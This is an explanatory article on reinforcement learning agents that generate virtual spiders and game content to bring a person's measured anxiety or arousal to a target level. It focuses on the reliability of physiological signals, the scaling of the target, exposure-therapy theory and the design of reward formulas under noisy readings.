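# Reinforcement learning that generates content to bring a person to a target state: designing the reward when the human response is noisy and unknown

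## How the loop works: content, person, reading and reward

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and learns to favour the actions that bring higher rewards. When the agent plays a game, the reward is usually the score. In a small group of systems, the reward is based on a person's response instead. The agent generates something for the person to watch, hear or play, a sensor or questionnaire records the response, and the agent changes the content until the response matches a target state chosen beforehand, such as an anxiety level of 7 out of 10 or excitement that climbs steadily through a car race.

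*Spiders Based on Anxiety* (Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger, 2024) describes one such system, built at the University of Alberta, which generates virtual spiders intended for exposure therapy. In this treatment for phobias, the patient meets the feared thing in gradually stronger forms until the fear weakens. Virtual reality makes the spiders easy to supply, but the therapist still has to pick a suitable one for each patient, which takes time, some technical skill and a good guess about what the patient fears. In the Alberta system, the therapist sets only the target anxiety level, and the agent searches for a spider that produces it.

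### One spider every twenty seconds

The person wears a headset and has a sensor on the left palm. The spider in the headset has six adjustable attributes, which are the system's content parameters:

| Attribute | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | standing | walking | jumping |
| Amount of movement | slight | moderate | too much |
| Closeness | far away | in the middle | very close |
| Largeness | small | medium | large |
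| Hairiness | without hair | with hair | – |
| Colour | grey | red | black |

Five attributes with three values each and one with two give 486 possible spiders (3⁵ × 2). The researchers took the attributes from a survey by Philip Lindner and colleagues, in which 194 people afraid of spiders rated what frightened them. The researchers ordered the colours for convenience and admit that the order may not match how frightening anyone actually finds them.

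Each session with spiders starts with all six attributes at 0, which produces a small, grey, hairless spider standing far off. Every 20 seconds the system takes a reading, and the agent raises or lowers one attribute by one step. One spider and one reading make up a trial. The reading is the skin conductance level, the slowly changing electrical conductance of the skin, which rises with sweating and serves as a sign of arousal. Its range varies from person to person, so the system rescales it, setting the lowest value during two minutes in a calm virtual landscape to 0 and an assumed ceiling of 20 microsiemens to 10. The system then compares the rescaled reading with the therapist's target level to compute the reward, which is 1 for an exact match and falls towards −1 as the reading moves away from the target.

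The researchers chose the 20-second interval after a pilot with three people, to give a change in skin conductance time to show without boring participants. In the main study the target stayed at 3 for 140 seconds and then at 7 for another 140, enough time for seven spiders at each level. The most extreme spider is eleven single steps from the mildest, so even an agent that never wasted a move would need 220 of those 280 seconds to get there. The researchers accepted this slow progress because small steps lower the risk of harming a participant, and changing only one attribute at a time makes its effect easier to see.

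### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The *state* is the description of the situation that the agent receives before it acts. In the spider system, it is the current spider, written as six numbers in the order of the table. For example, [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1] is a small, hairless, red spider walking about at middle distance. This state is separate from the target state, which is a state of the person. The six numbers include neither the person's anxiety nor the therapist's target, so the agent learns about the person only through the reward.

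An *action* changes one attribute by one step. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing the next action, and learning means improving that rule. The Alberta agent uses a table that lists every combination of spider and action, with an estimate of the immediate and later reward the action will bring. It looks up the current spider, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and corrects the estimate when the reward arrives.

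*Exploration* means showing content that is not the current best guess in order to learn its effect. The Alberta agent does this by picking an action at random one time in twenty on average, which amounts to less than one deliberate experiment over fourteen spiders. Most of its exploration happens because the table contains nothing useful at first, so the early choices are random.

Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues give an example, lightly edited from their logs, with a target reading of 7. The spider [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1] produces a reading of 4 and a reward of 0.47. The agent increases the amount of movement, and the reading rises to 6 and the reward to 0.93. Then the agent makes the spider jump, and the reading reaches 7 and the reward 1.

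### The response function

Behind every reading lies a relation that one can write as

*y* = *fᵢ*(*x*, *t*) + noise

where *y* is the reading, *x* the content, *i* the person and *t* the time. The function *fᵢ* is the response function, and the whole difficulty of the subject comes from it. It is unknown because nobody has measured this person's response to these spiders beforehand, and showing all 486 for 20 seconds each would take two hours and 42 minutes. It differs between people because people fear different things: the spiders that provoked the strongest reactions in the Alberta study's 22 participants fell into eight groups. It drifts because a response weakens as similar content comes round again, an effect called habituation. The noise is everything else that moves the reading, and with skin conductance that includes amusement as well as fear.

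An earlier version of the system gives an idea of what such a function might look like. During the COVID-19 pandemic, when the team could not bring people into the laboratory, Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger (2021), in *Arachnophobia Exposure Therapy using Experience-driven Procedural Content Generation via Reinforcement Learning (EDPCGRL)*, used 100 simulated people, each of them a formula. One of these reads

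stress = 1.37 × (0.97*a*₁ + 0.87*a*₂ + 0.07*a*₃ + 0.63*a*₄ + 0.67*a*₅ + 0.77*a*₆)

with the six attributes in the order of the table and 1.37 as the factor that stretches the result to a scale of 0 to 10. For this simulated person one step of locomotion adds 1.3 points of stress, and one step of closeness adds 0.1. An agent that has found this out will not waste trials on distance.

The formula is much easier to work with than a real person's response. It has no *t* and no noise, and it adds the attributes together, so jumping has the same effect whether the spider is near or far. With a real participant, a reading that goes from 5 to 6 after the spider has grown may reflect the spider's size, the passing of time or noise, and a single trial isn't enough to separate them.

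### Two ways to miss

An agent that seeks the strongest possible response can treat every increase in the reading as progress, but an agent that seeks a target can miss it on either side. If the therapist wants a 7, a reading of 4 means that the spider is too mild, and a reading of 10 means that it is too frightening. A therapist would treat these as different mistakes, but the Alberta reward is symmetrical and gives both readings 0.47. Because the reward depends only on the distance from the target, the agent needs further trials to learn whether to make the spider milder or more frightening.

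Both kinds of miss occurred in an experiment with 36 people diagnosed with arachnophobia. Kritikos, Alevizopoulos and Koutsouris (2021), in *Personalized Virtual Reality Human-Computer Interaction for Psychiatric and Neurological Illnesses*, showed half of them the same pre-recorded spider scene, which included one minute meant to cause high anxiety. Judging by the skin sensor readings, one participant was more anxious than intended for 50 of those 60 seconds and another was less anxious than intended for 54 of them, so averaging the two would hide both misses.

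The target is sometimes the middle of the scale. *Multimodal Physiological Decoding Reveals Individualized Arousal Dynamics in Closed-Loop Neurofeedback* (2026) found an inverted U between arousal and performance on a demanding sensorimotor task. People did best at a moderate level, so pushing arousal as high as possible would be a bad policy for that task. The best level also shifted over time.

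One advantage of seeking a target rather than the maximum is that more spiders qualify. Under the formula above, dozens of the 486 spiders score within half a point of 7, while only one is the most frightening. The agent needs to find just one of those dozens, and it can try others if habituation weakens the person's response to the first.

### From game levels to human signals

The idea comes from video games. Procedural content generation, which means making game content by algorithm, goes back at least to *Rogue* in 1980, and for a long time its main purpose was variety. In *Experience-Driven Procedural Content Generation* (2011), Yannakakis and Togelius proposed using a model of the player's experience to guide the generation. They treat experience as a function of the content and the player, which is the response function without time as an input. They add to this model a way of representing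 the content, a measure of its quality, and a generator that searches for the best content.

Yannakakis and Togelius's main example is a clone of *Super Mario Bros*. Hundreds of players tried pairs of levels and ranked them for fun, frustration, anxiety and other states. Neural networks learned to predict those rankings from the level and the player's style, and this early system then searched for the level that maximised predicted fun. Yannakakis and Togelius also recognised that players' states would be hard to measure, because questions interrupt the game and signals such as physiological responses are often noisy, delayed and coarse.

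*PCGRL* (Khalifa, Bontrager and colleagues, 2020) introduced reinforcement learning by treating level design as a sequence of small decisions. Its agent starts from a random level, changes one tile at a time, and earns a reward when a change brings the level closer to a goal, such as a dungeon with exactly one player, one key and one door. The agent learns a policy for making levels and needs no existing levels to learn from. A program can check the goal as often as needed by inspecting the level, and each agent trained for 100 million frames, whereas the spider agent gets fourteen trials in a session. Even within games, the method spread slowly. *PCGRL+* (2024) reports limited uptake, and *PCGRLLM* (2025) still lists reward design among the long-standing difficulties.

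Shu, Liu and Yannakakis (2021) joined the two lines of work in *Experience-Driven PCG via Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent strings together segments of *Super Mario Bros*, and its reward is based on the game designer Raph Koster's idea that a game is fun when its patterns are neither too familiar nor too strange. They computed how much each segment differs from the ones just before it and set a target band from 0.26 to 0.94. Inside the band the reward is zero. Outside it, the reward is minus the squared distance to the nearer edge. The agent is therefore penalised for both too little and too much difference, but the reward doesn't use any player's response. The band comes from levels made by human designers, and an artificial player checks only that the level can be finished.

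*Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers* (Barthet, Branco and colleagues, 2024) bases its reward on human data. It uses recordings of a rally game in which more than 100 people marked how their arousal rose and fell. The designer of an experience sets a target arousal curve, the agent builds a racetrack, and the reward is minus the distance between the target curve and the predicted one. Maximising arousal is a special case, with the target at the top of the scale. No people take part while the agent learns. An artificial driver drives the track, and a program predicts the change in arousal from the most similar moments in the recordings.

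The Alberta system uses a live person in that role, which limits the number of trials. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025), which uses visual feedback to regulate people's behaviour, first trains a simulated person to provide unlimited data, then trains the agent that will interact with users. *Introducing ReTiNA-Cinema* (2026) uses the viewer's live physiological signals to continuously reshape a generated film, but its effects on attention and engagement have not yet been evaluated.

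### Rules written in advance

The usual alternative to a learning agent is a set of hand-written rules. In the adaptive half of the experiment by Kritikos and colleagues, the difference between the intended and the measured skin signal determined how often spiders appeared, how big and fast they were, how high they jumped and how likely they were to approach. The formulas were the same for every patient. The sign of the difference showed whether the signal was too high or too low, information the Alberta reward lacks. The 18 patients whose own signal drove the scene stayed within the intended range for about 45 seconds of the low-anxiety minute and 40 seconds of the high-anxiety minute, roughly twice as long as those who watched the recording, so feedback evidently helps considerably even without learning.

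Such rules cannot detect that an attribute has no effect on a particular person. They assume that bigger, faster and closer spiders frighten everybody, by amounts fixed in advance. This assumption does little harm while all the features increase together, because some of them are bound to frighten the person. It does more harm when the system may change only one attribute at a time. The Alberta team imposed that limit on its comparison rules, which choose at random among the attributes that the formulas would alter. In the team's example, the rules first raise the amount of movement, and anxiety goes from 4 to 5. They then make the spider jump, and anxiety stays at 5. They raise the amount of movement again, and anxiety reaches 7.

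The rules don't change after the wasted step, so the same person may get it again next time. A learning agent would have lowered its estimate of that action's value. Its early trials are clumsy, as the Alberta researchers expected, but it does not depend on their guesses about what is frightening. If someone fears grey spiders more than black ones, a rule that treats black as the stronger colour will keep changing the colour in the wrong direction, whereas the agent can learn to shift it towards grey.

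## Choosing the target and the measurement

The learning agent and the hand-written rules both act on a measurement of the person, and neither can correct a measurement that is barely related to anxiety. Before any learning starts, the designer has to pick a signal, put it on a scale and choose a point on that scale as the target. A mistake in any of these choices can make the agent steer the person toward the wrong state.

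### What each signal measures

The sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, controls the sweat glands of the palm and therefore the conductance of the skin there. The Alberta system measures the skin conductance level, which changes slowly. Skin conductance responses are brief rises above that level that follow particular events. *Effects of verbal instructions and physical threat removal prior to extinction training*, an experiment on learned fear, counted a rise as a response only if it began between 0.9 and 4 seconds after the cue.

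Such quick feedback could help an agent with little time, but often no response appears. In *Stimulation of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, another fear-learning experiment, about 64% of trials on the first day and 70% on the second produced no detectable response. The level always has a value, so it suits a system that takes one reading per spider.

Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats, and it tends to fall under stress. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues found that it changed when 23 people went from a calm landscape to a virtual morgue full of spiders, although the morgue itself may have caused some of the change. Variability takes longer to measure than heart rate. *An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms* cites a study of 467 volunteers in which 10 seconds were enough for heart rate, but one common measure of variability needed 30 seconds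 and another needed 240. According to *Minimal Window Duration for Accurate HRV Recording in Athletes*, the European and American professional societies recommend five minutes, which is longer than a whole Alberta session with spiders.

EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, follows that activity almost instantly but is not necessarily the best guide to arousal. *Multimodal Physiological Decoding Reveals Individualized Arousal Dynamics in Closed-Loop Neurofeedback* used recordings of 16 people steering a simulated aircraft through rings that got smaller. A neural network given heart, breathing, skin and pupil signals ranked a hard moment above an easy one 93% of the time, compared with 85% for the same kind of network given only EEG. Both networks were trained with ring size as the measure of difficulty, so the scores show how well they detected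 a demanding task, which need not be a frightening one.

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in the brain, lags several seconds behind the activity, and requires the person to lie in a scanner. Self-report needs no sensor. The Alberta participants had a distress scale from 0 to 100 in view throughout and could change their rating at any moment. Self-report is the only one of these signals obtained by asking the person directly about distress, but it takes some of the person's attention, and people may report what they think the experimenter expects.

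### How repeatable the readings are

Researchers often express reliability as an intraclass correlation. A value near 1 means that measuring people again would give much the same differences between them, and a value near 0 means that the measured differences are mostly noise.

*Robust group- but limited individual-level (longitudinal) reliability* (Klingelhöfer-Jens, Ehlers and colleagues, 2022) uses data from 120 people who did the same fear-learning experiment twice. *Ambulatory physiological measures obtained under naturalistic urban mobility conditions have acceptable reliability* (Korkmaz, Knauth and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings from 26 people who took the same city walk twice. *Reliability of task-based fMRI in the dorsal horn* reports responses to painful heat, and *Reliability of Physiological Responses Induced by Basic Emotions* (Jang, Byun and colleagues, 2019) reports the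 responses of 12 students who watched a new set of film clips every week. The city-walk figures are ordinary correlations, and the others are intraclass correlations.

| Study | Repeated after | Skin conductance | Heart | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klingelhöfer-Jens and colleagues | six months | 0.03 to 0.61 (responses) | – | −0.19 to 0.70 |
| Korkmaz and colleagues | about a week | 0.53 (level), 0.28 (number of responses), 0.60 (size of responses) | 0.53 (rate), 0.50 (variability) | – |
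| *Reliability of task-based fMRI in the dorsal horn* | a second day | 0.77 (responses) | 0.77 (beat interval) | 0.72 |
| Jang and colleagues, fear clips | ten weekly sessions | 0.30 before the clip, 0.91 during it (level) | 0.40 before, 0.94 during (rate) | – |

The spread within the table shows that a signal's reliability depends on the situation in which it is measured. Pupil size is an extreme case. It scored 0.34 in the heat experiment, but *Measures of Listening Effort Are Multidimensional* rates its reliability as excellent, compared with good for EEG alpha power and only fair for skin conductance.

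Brain scans have poor test-retest reliability. *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* pooled 90 experiments and found an average of 0.397. Klingelhöfer-Jens and colleagues found 0.17 while people were learning to fear a cue and 0.01 while they were unlearning it. In the learning phase, the brain areas active in the two sessions overlapped by 62% for the group as a whole but by less than 8% for the average individual. A signal can therefore support a sound finding about groups but be too unreliable for steering one person.

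Even a measure with high reliability in the table may not suit an agent. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) explains that reliability in psychology usually concerns how consistently a measure tells people apart, but the spider agent has to tell whether the same person is calm or afraid. In the film study, the fear clips raised the average skin conductance level from 4.6 to 5.4 microsiemens, while the readings during those clips had a standard deviation of 2.7. The excellent reliability of 0.91 may mainly reflect that some people always have sweatier hands than others.

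*The 'Threat of Scream' paradigm* (Beaurenaut, Tokarski and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the agent's problem. For an hour, participants alternated between periods when they might hear a scream at any time and periods when they knew they would not. Skin conductance level and self-reported anxiety both rose under threat. The average correlation between a person's skin conductance and their own anxiety ratings was 0.21 in a first experiment with 26 people and 0.33 in a second with 33. Correlations of that size account for about 4% and 11% of the variation in the ratings.

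Roughly 20% of healthy adults give hardly any skin response, according to Rocha and colleagues. *Navigating the garden of forking paths for data exclusions* found that fear-learning studies had excluded between 0% and 14% of their participants for this reason, using definitions that differed between studies, and *Neural Control of Autonomic Arousal During Threat Anticipation* reports 9 non-responders among 69 recruits. These figures concern brief responses, so a non-responder's skin conductance level may still change. But if the level is flat too, the agent gets the same reward whatever it shows and learns nothing. Measuring the response to a sudden noise before the session would identify most of these people.

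### A scale that some people cannot climb

With *m* for the person's resting minimum and *c* for the current conductance, the Alberta scale and its assumed maximum of 20 microsiemens give

reading = 10 × (*c* − *m*) / (20 − *m*)

which the system then turns into a whole number. Take a person with a resting minimum of 2 microsiemens who never goes above 10, however frightened. The highest possible reading is 10 × 8/18, or 4.4. A reading of 7 would require 14.6 microsiemens, which this person's skin cannot produce. A lower resting level would not help much, because even with a minimum of 0 the reading stops at 5.

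With a target of 7, the agent earns more reward the closer the reading gets to 7. No spider brings this person's reading up to 7, so the agent keeps strengthening the spider. It ends up maximising fear, although it was meant to bring fear to a set level.

The low target is also wrong for this person. A reading of 3 corresponds to 7.4 microsiemens, which is two thirds of the way from their minimum to their maximum. The agent would therefore aim for nearly a 7 on the person's own scale during the phase that the therapist intended to be mild.

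Nobody knows how many people are in this position, but the average rise during Jang and colleagues' fear clips would be worth only half a point on the Alberta scale. Stronger stress can produce a much larger rise. In *A new paradigm to induce mental stress*, participants who learned that they would have to sing a song showed an average rise of 10.9 microsiemens. From a resting level of 5, that would give a reading of 7.3. Some of the Alberta participants did reach 7, so some people can reach the target and others cannot, and the system cannot determine in advance whether the person wearing the headset can.

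One remedy is to divide each response by the largest that person gave. Fear-learning researchers often do this, and they include responses to electric shocks when finding the largest. The Alberta researchers considered startling participants to find the top of their range, but decided against it to spare them distress. The flight-simulator analysis instead used a ten-minute calibration session, setting the 5th percentile of the arousal estimates to 0 and the 95th to 100. This method needs no startle, and a single outlier cannot distort it. But the session must include some strong moments, or mild interest will count as the top of the scale.

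Scaling to a personal maximum can also add noise, because an error in that one value affects every reading. When Klingelhöfer-Jens and colleagues scaled log-transformed responses to each person's maximum, agreement between odd and even trials in the same session mostly fell. For an agent steering one person, though, some extra noise seems a smaller problem than a target the person can't reach.

The resting minimum, which sets the bottom of the scale, can also be wrong. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* (Bruder, Scharer and Peters, 2021) found that virtual reality raised skin conductance level by itself, whether people were exploring a café or a casino. A baseline taken before the headset goes on would make that rise look like fear. The Alberta team avoided this error by taking theirs inside a virtual landscape. Resting levels still vary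 from one occasion to the next, as the film study shows. If the resting minimum is measured as 6 microsiemens instead of 4, a conductance of 10 gives a reading of 2.9 instead of 3.8.

### Arousal and anxiety

Skin conductance rises when a person is aroused, whether or not they are anxious. When the Alberta researchers asked their 22 participants to compare the two versions of the system, 19 found the learning agent's spider more stressful and 17 found it more exciting. Many participants evidently felt both, and a single number cannot separate stress from excitement.

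Lin, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Landscape of Affective Extended Reality*, reviewed 82 systems that infer emotions from bodily signals in virtual or augmented reality. They note that a raised heart rate may indicate anxiety in a therapy program and excitement in a game. The designer uses the setting to decide which emotion the signal indicates. This works when the setting allows only one explanation, but a large spider that suddenly jumps can frighten one person and make another laugh.

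Not every pleasant feeling causes this confusion. Skin conductance fell slightly, from 4.3 to 3.9 microsiemens, while people watched Jang and colleagues' happy clips of weddings and victories, whereas fear and disgust each raised it by 0.8. The risk comes from thrills, surprises and jokes, which a system that generates jumping spiders might well produce.

Psychologists disagree about how far better sensors could help. Some define an emotion as a coordinated change in body, behaviour and experience, so good enough sensors should detect it. Others hold that these systems are only loosely connected, or even independent. The weak correlations in the scream experiments fit a loose connection better. If the connection is loose, occasionally asking the person how they feel provides information that no sensor can.

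### Ratings as numbers or as an order

Self-reports are more reliable for ranking feelings than for measuring their intensity. If someone rates one spider 6 and a later one 7, we can be fairly confident that the second was more frightening, but much less confident that the step from 6 to 7 equals the step from 2 to 3, or that this person's 7 matches anyone else's. *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions* (Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso, 2017) argues that people judge a feeling by comparing it with others they have had, so a report gives an order and little more. The early *Super Mario* work followed the same principle by asking players which of two levels was more fun.

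In the Alberta study, the researchers treated the questionnaire answers as ordinal and reported medians, but they treated the distress ratings as ordinary numbers, averaging them and computing squared distances from 30 and 70.

If ratings carry only an order, an agent with a numeric target cannot rely on distances from that target. Suppose the target is 7 and a person rates one spider 4 and another 9. The second spider is closer, by 2 points against 3. But relabelling 4, 7 and 9 as 6, 7 and 10 keeps the order and makes the first spider closer, by 1 point against 3. A reward based on distance would then favour a different spider, even though nothing about the person had changed. The relabelled ratings still show whether each spider was above, below or level with the target.

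A target of 7 then means "about as frightening as the thing this person called a 7". An experimenter could make that explicit by showing a few reference spiders first and asking afterwards whether each new one was more or less frightening than a chosen reference. But the person has to remember the reference, and the answers give the agent only the direction of the difference, not its size, which is a significant loss when it has only fourteen trials.

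The same doubt applies to the sensor. Although microsiemens are proper units, equal steps in conductance may not reflect equal steps in anxiety. Numeric ratings are still useful when the differences are large, as between the averages of 38 under threat and 23 in safety in the first scream experiment. It would be reasonable to treat a 3 and a 7 as different, but not to let an agent rework the spider because the rating was a 6.

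### How long to wait for a reading

The skin takes time to respond, so a reading taken too early will understate the effect of a new spider. Suppose the new spider would eventually raise the reading from 4 to 7, and the reading approaches its new value exponentially with a time constant of 10 seconds.

| Length of trial | Reading at the end | Trials in 280 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5.9 | 28 |
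| 20 seconds | 6.6 | 14 |
| 40 seconds | 6.9 | 7 |

With 10-second trials, more than a third of the response arrives after the next spider has appeared and is credited to that spider instead. With 40-second trials, almost none of the response arrives late, but the agent gets half as many trials as in the Alberta system. The wait should probably be longer after a step down, because arousal tends to build faster than it fades. The flight-simulator analysis used the same assumption to smooth its arousal estimate, with a time constant of 0.75 seconds for rises and 1.5 seconds for falls.

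A longer trial also averages out some of the noise in the reward. If the errors at successive moments were independent, averaging over twice the time would reduce the noise by about 30%. In a slow signal such as skin conductance level, errors at successive moments are strongly correlated, so the reduction is smaller.

Waiting does not correct for drift. The level can shift with room temperature or habituation, and it fell over the hour in both scream experiments. A falling baseline makes the person look calmer than they are, so the agent shows a stronger spider. Beaurenaut and colleagues recorded a new one-minute baseline before every block, and the gap between threat and safety stayed about the same even as the level fell. With a minute's rest before each spider, a trial in the Alberta system would take 80 seconds, and only three would fit into the 280 seconds. A new baseline between the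 low and the high phase would be a less time-consuming compromise.

### Whether reaching a fear level helps

Even with perfect measurement, a target is worth aiming for only if reaching it helps the person. The flight simulator study targeted the moderate arousal at which people flew best, about 51 on a 100-point scale. People tended to do worse the further they strayed from the best course, although the correlations were modest (−0.24 to −0.28). The Alberta researchers chose their targets, 3 and 7, only because the two levels are well apart and avoid the ends of the scale. They tested people without arachnophobia and did not measure whether anyone's fear of spiders declined.

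Michelle Craske and colleagues, who developed the inhibitory-learning account of exposure therapy, give a reason to doubt that a fear level can serve as a dose. They argue that exposure leaves the old association between spiders and danger in place and builds a competing one between spiders and safety. The fear returns whenever the old association overrides the new one, for example after a long break or in an unfamiliar place. The gap between what the patient expected and what happened strengthens the new association. A patient who was sure that the spider would leap at their face, and finds that it doesn't, may therefore learn more at a fear level of 4 than a patient who sits through a 7 without any expectation being proved wrong. If they are right, how frightened the patient was and how far the fear fell during the session are poor predictors of how the patient will be doing a month later.

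The older view, which Edna Foa and Michael Kozak set out in 1986 as emotional processing theory, gives fear a larger role. They argued that a patient's fear memory must be activated before new information can correct it. They took activation during the session, and a decline in fear within and between sessions, as signs that the treatment is working. On this view, showing the patient a spider that provokes no fear does not help, and a system that can reliably provoke fear would be useful.

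Klingelhöfer-Jens and colleagues collected mixed evidence on whether a decline in fear during treatment predicts the outcome. Some studies of patients found no relation between the decline within a session and the outcome, while another found a link. Declines between sessions went with better outcomes when researchers measured distress or heart rate, but not when they measured skin conductance responses. In favor of a link, the drug D-cycloserine, which aids learning, improved lasting results only in people whose fear had already fallen during the session. In the researchers' own data, skin conductance responses at the end of the unlearning phase never predicted the responses after an unpleasant event had revived the fear. This is a problem for a system that uses skin conductance to measure progress, though the result comes from laboratory cues and healthy volunteers.

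Most of this evidence concerns how far fear falls, whereas the Alberta agent tries to hold it at a set level. If the patient grows calmer, the agent makes the spider more frightening, so the readings don't show the decline that Foa and Kozak would look for. The decline would show up in the content instead, because the agent would need an increasingly frightening spider to keep fear at 7.

Neither theory gives a reason to target 7 specifically. The activation view supports a minimum level of fear, enough to activate the memory, so a therapist who holds it could set a broad target range and let the agent vary the fear within it. A therapist who follows Craske would want to measure the patient's expectations instead. Before each spider, the system could ask how likely the patient thinks it is that the feared event will happen, and ask again afterwards. The target state would then be a large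 drop between the two answers, and the agent would look for the spiders that surprise this patient most.

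## Writing a reward for a noisy reading

Once the therapist has chosen a target, the designer has to write a formula that turns each reading into a reward. This formula sets how much worse a large miss is than a small one, and whether a reading of 10 counts as worse than a reading of 4. It also affects how many trials the agent needs, because some formulas discard information in the reading.

### The bell-shaped reward

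The Alberta reward is a bell curve centred on the target and stretched to run from −1 to 1. Write *y* for the reading, *τ* for the target and exp(*x*) for *e* to the power *x*. The formula that Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues gave in 2021 then simplifies to

reward = 1 − 2 × [1 − exp(−(*y* − *τ*)² / 2*w*²)] / [1 − exp(−*D*² / 2*w*²)]

where *w* is the width of the bell and *D* is the distance from the target to the farther end of the scale. The width is half the range of the scale, so it is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. For a target of 7, the farther end is 0, *D* is 7, and the formula becomes

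reward = 1 − 3.2 × [1 − exp(−(*y* − 7)² / 50)]

A reading of 4 misses the target of 7 by 3. Since exp(−9/50) is 0.835, the reward is 1 − 3.2 × 0.165, or 0.47. For a reading of 6, exp(−1/50) is 0.980 and the reward is 0.94 (the team's worked example has 0.93). The reward is 1 for a reading of 7 and −1 for a reading of 0.

The top of the bell is quite flat. Missing the target by one point lowers the reward by 0.06, and missing by two lowers it by 0.25. A narrower bell would separate near misses better but give the agent less guidance far from the target. With a width of 2, a reading of 6 would get a reward of 0.76, and the reward would rise only from −1 to −0.92 as the reading climbed from 0 to 2. An agent that starts every session with the mildest spider needs a reward that rises clearly over that range.

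The flat top did no harm in the team's first tests because the simulated people's responses had no noise, so even a difference of 0.06 was easy to detect.

### Other ways to score a miss

The simplest alternative is the absolute error, the distance between reading and target. The squared error makes large misses count for much more. A tolerance band treats every reading within a set distance of the target as a success and every other reading as a failure. With a target of 7 and a band of one point either side, the rewards are:

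| Reading | Bell | Minus absolute error | Minus squared error | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 or 8 | 0.94 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 or 9 | 0.75 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 or 10 | 0.47 | −3 | −9 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −5 | −25 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | −7 | −49 | 0 |

Near the target, the bell is almost a squared error, since 1 − 0.064 × (*y* − 7)² gives nearly the same rewards. Farther away it levels off, which limits the effect of an outlier. Suppose one spider produces a 7 nine times out of ten, but on the tenth showing an electrode slips and the reading is 0. Another spider produces a 5 every time. The squared errors average 4.9 for the first spider and 4 for the second, so an agent using squared error would prefer the second, which never produces a 7. The bell gives them average rewards of 0.80 and 0.75, so it favours the first spider. The absolute error and the band do too, by wider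 margins.

The band has the opposite weakness. It gives no reward for going from 2 to 5, so an agent that starts far below the target can't tell which way to move until it reaches the band by chance. Shu and colleagues avoided this for *Super Mario* levels by using a penalty that grows with distance from the band.

A designer may care about the whole course of the response, not only the reading at the end of each trial. The racetrack system of Barthet and colleagues uses the negative of the area between the target curve and the predicted one as its reward. They chose this measure because it is robust to noise and outliers. When both curves cover the same period, the area is the absolute error summed over time.

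The area scores a short, severe miss the same as a long, slight one. If the target is 7, a minute at 10 and three minutes at 6 each add 180 point-seconds, though a patient would hardly consider them equal. Squaring the distance before adding it up makes the minute at 10 count three times as much as the three minutes at 6. *Bayesian Optimization for Function-Valued Responses under Min-Max Criteria* (2025) judges a curve by its worst point, which makes the minute at 10 count nine times as much if the distances are still squared. But a single faulty reading can then give a whole session a bad score.

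Curve matching also yields few rewards. If the agent gets one number for a 280-second curve, it can't tell which of fourteen spiders made the match worse. Curve matching makes more sense when a program can simulate thousands of complete curves, as in the racetrack system, than when one person has to sit through each of them.

### What noise adds to the score

Suppose a spider's readings average *m* and scatter around that average with variance *σ*². Each reading is then *m* plus a random error, and its distance from the target is (*m* − *τ*) plus the same error. Squaring this gives (*m* − *τ*)², the squared error, and a cross term that averages out to zero. What remains is

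expected squared error = (*m* − *τ*)² + *σ*²

The first part is the squared bias, which penalizes being off target on average. The second part penalizes being unpredictable. *Robust Bayesian Target Value Optimization* (Hoffer, Ranftl and Geiger, 2023) uses this formula as the basis of a method for hitting targets.

If the noise is the same for every spider, it adds the same amount to every expected squared error, so the best spider stays the best, though the agent needs more trials to find it. But noise may well grow with intensity, since a jumping spider can terrify someone one time and amuse them the next. If a strong spider's readings average the target of 7 with a variance of 4, its expected squared error is 0 + 4 = 4. A milder spider whose readings average 5.5 with a variance of 1 has an expected squared error of 2.25 + 1 = 3.25, so it gets the better score even though its average is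 off target.

Other formulas don't reliably avoid this. If the noise follows a normal distribution and we ignore the ends of the scale, the two spiders compare as follows:

| Score | Averages 7, variance 4 | Averages 5.5, variance 1 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4.00 | 3.25 | 5.5 |
| Absolute error | 1.60 | 1.56 | 5.5 |
| Bell reward | 0.77 | 0.80 | 5.5 |
| Readings within 1 point of 7 | 38% | 30% | 7 |
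| Readings within 2 points of 7 | 68% | 69% | 5.5 |

Even the choice between a band of one point and a band of two reverses the result.

Whether the milder spider is the wrong choice depends on where the variance comes from. If the person's fear swings between 5 and 9, a therapist might prefer the steadier spider, and the score should favour it. If the fear stays at 7 and only the skin reading swings, the agent has chosen too mild a spider because of measurement error. Hoffer and colleagues tested their method on a forging machine, where the variation was in the metal itself. After three rounds, the method switched from a setting with a squared error of about 84 to one with about 527, because the second setting varied less. That is sensible for a factory that has to scrap parts outside the tolerance. With a skin sensor, nobody can cleanly separate changes in fear from noise in the reading.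 A calm baseline shows how much the reading varies at rest, but not how much it varies in front of a jumping spider.

### Too strong or too weak

The Alberta reward is symmetrical, so it also discards whether a reading was above or below the target. With a target of 7, the eleven possible readings yield only eight different rewards.

We can express the loss in trials. Suppose one spider has a true average score of 7 and another 6, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 1. How many times must the agent show each spider before the gap between their average scores is twice its standard error, the usual rough test that a difference is more than chance?

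With bell rewards, the noise lowers the two averages to 0.94 and 0.88, a gap of 0.06. Individual rewards scatter around these averages with standard deviations of 0.085 and 0.143. After *n* trials with each spider, the standard error of the gap is

√((0.085² + 0.143²) / *n*) = 0.167 / √*n*

For the gap to be twice this, √*n* must be 2 × 0.167 / 0.06, or about 5.6, so *n* is about 31.

With the readings themselves, the gap is 1 and its standard error is √(2/*n*). The gap is twice its standard error when *n* is 8.

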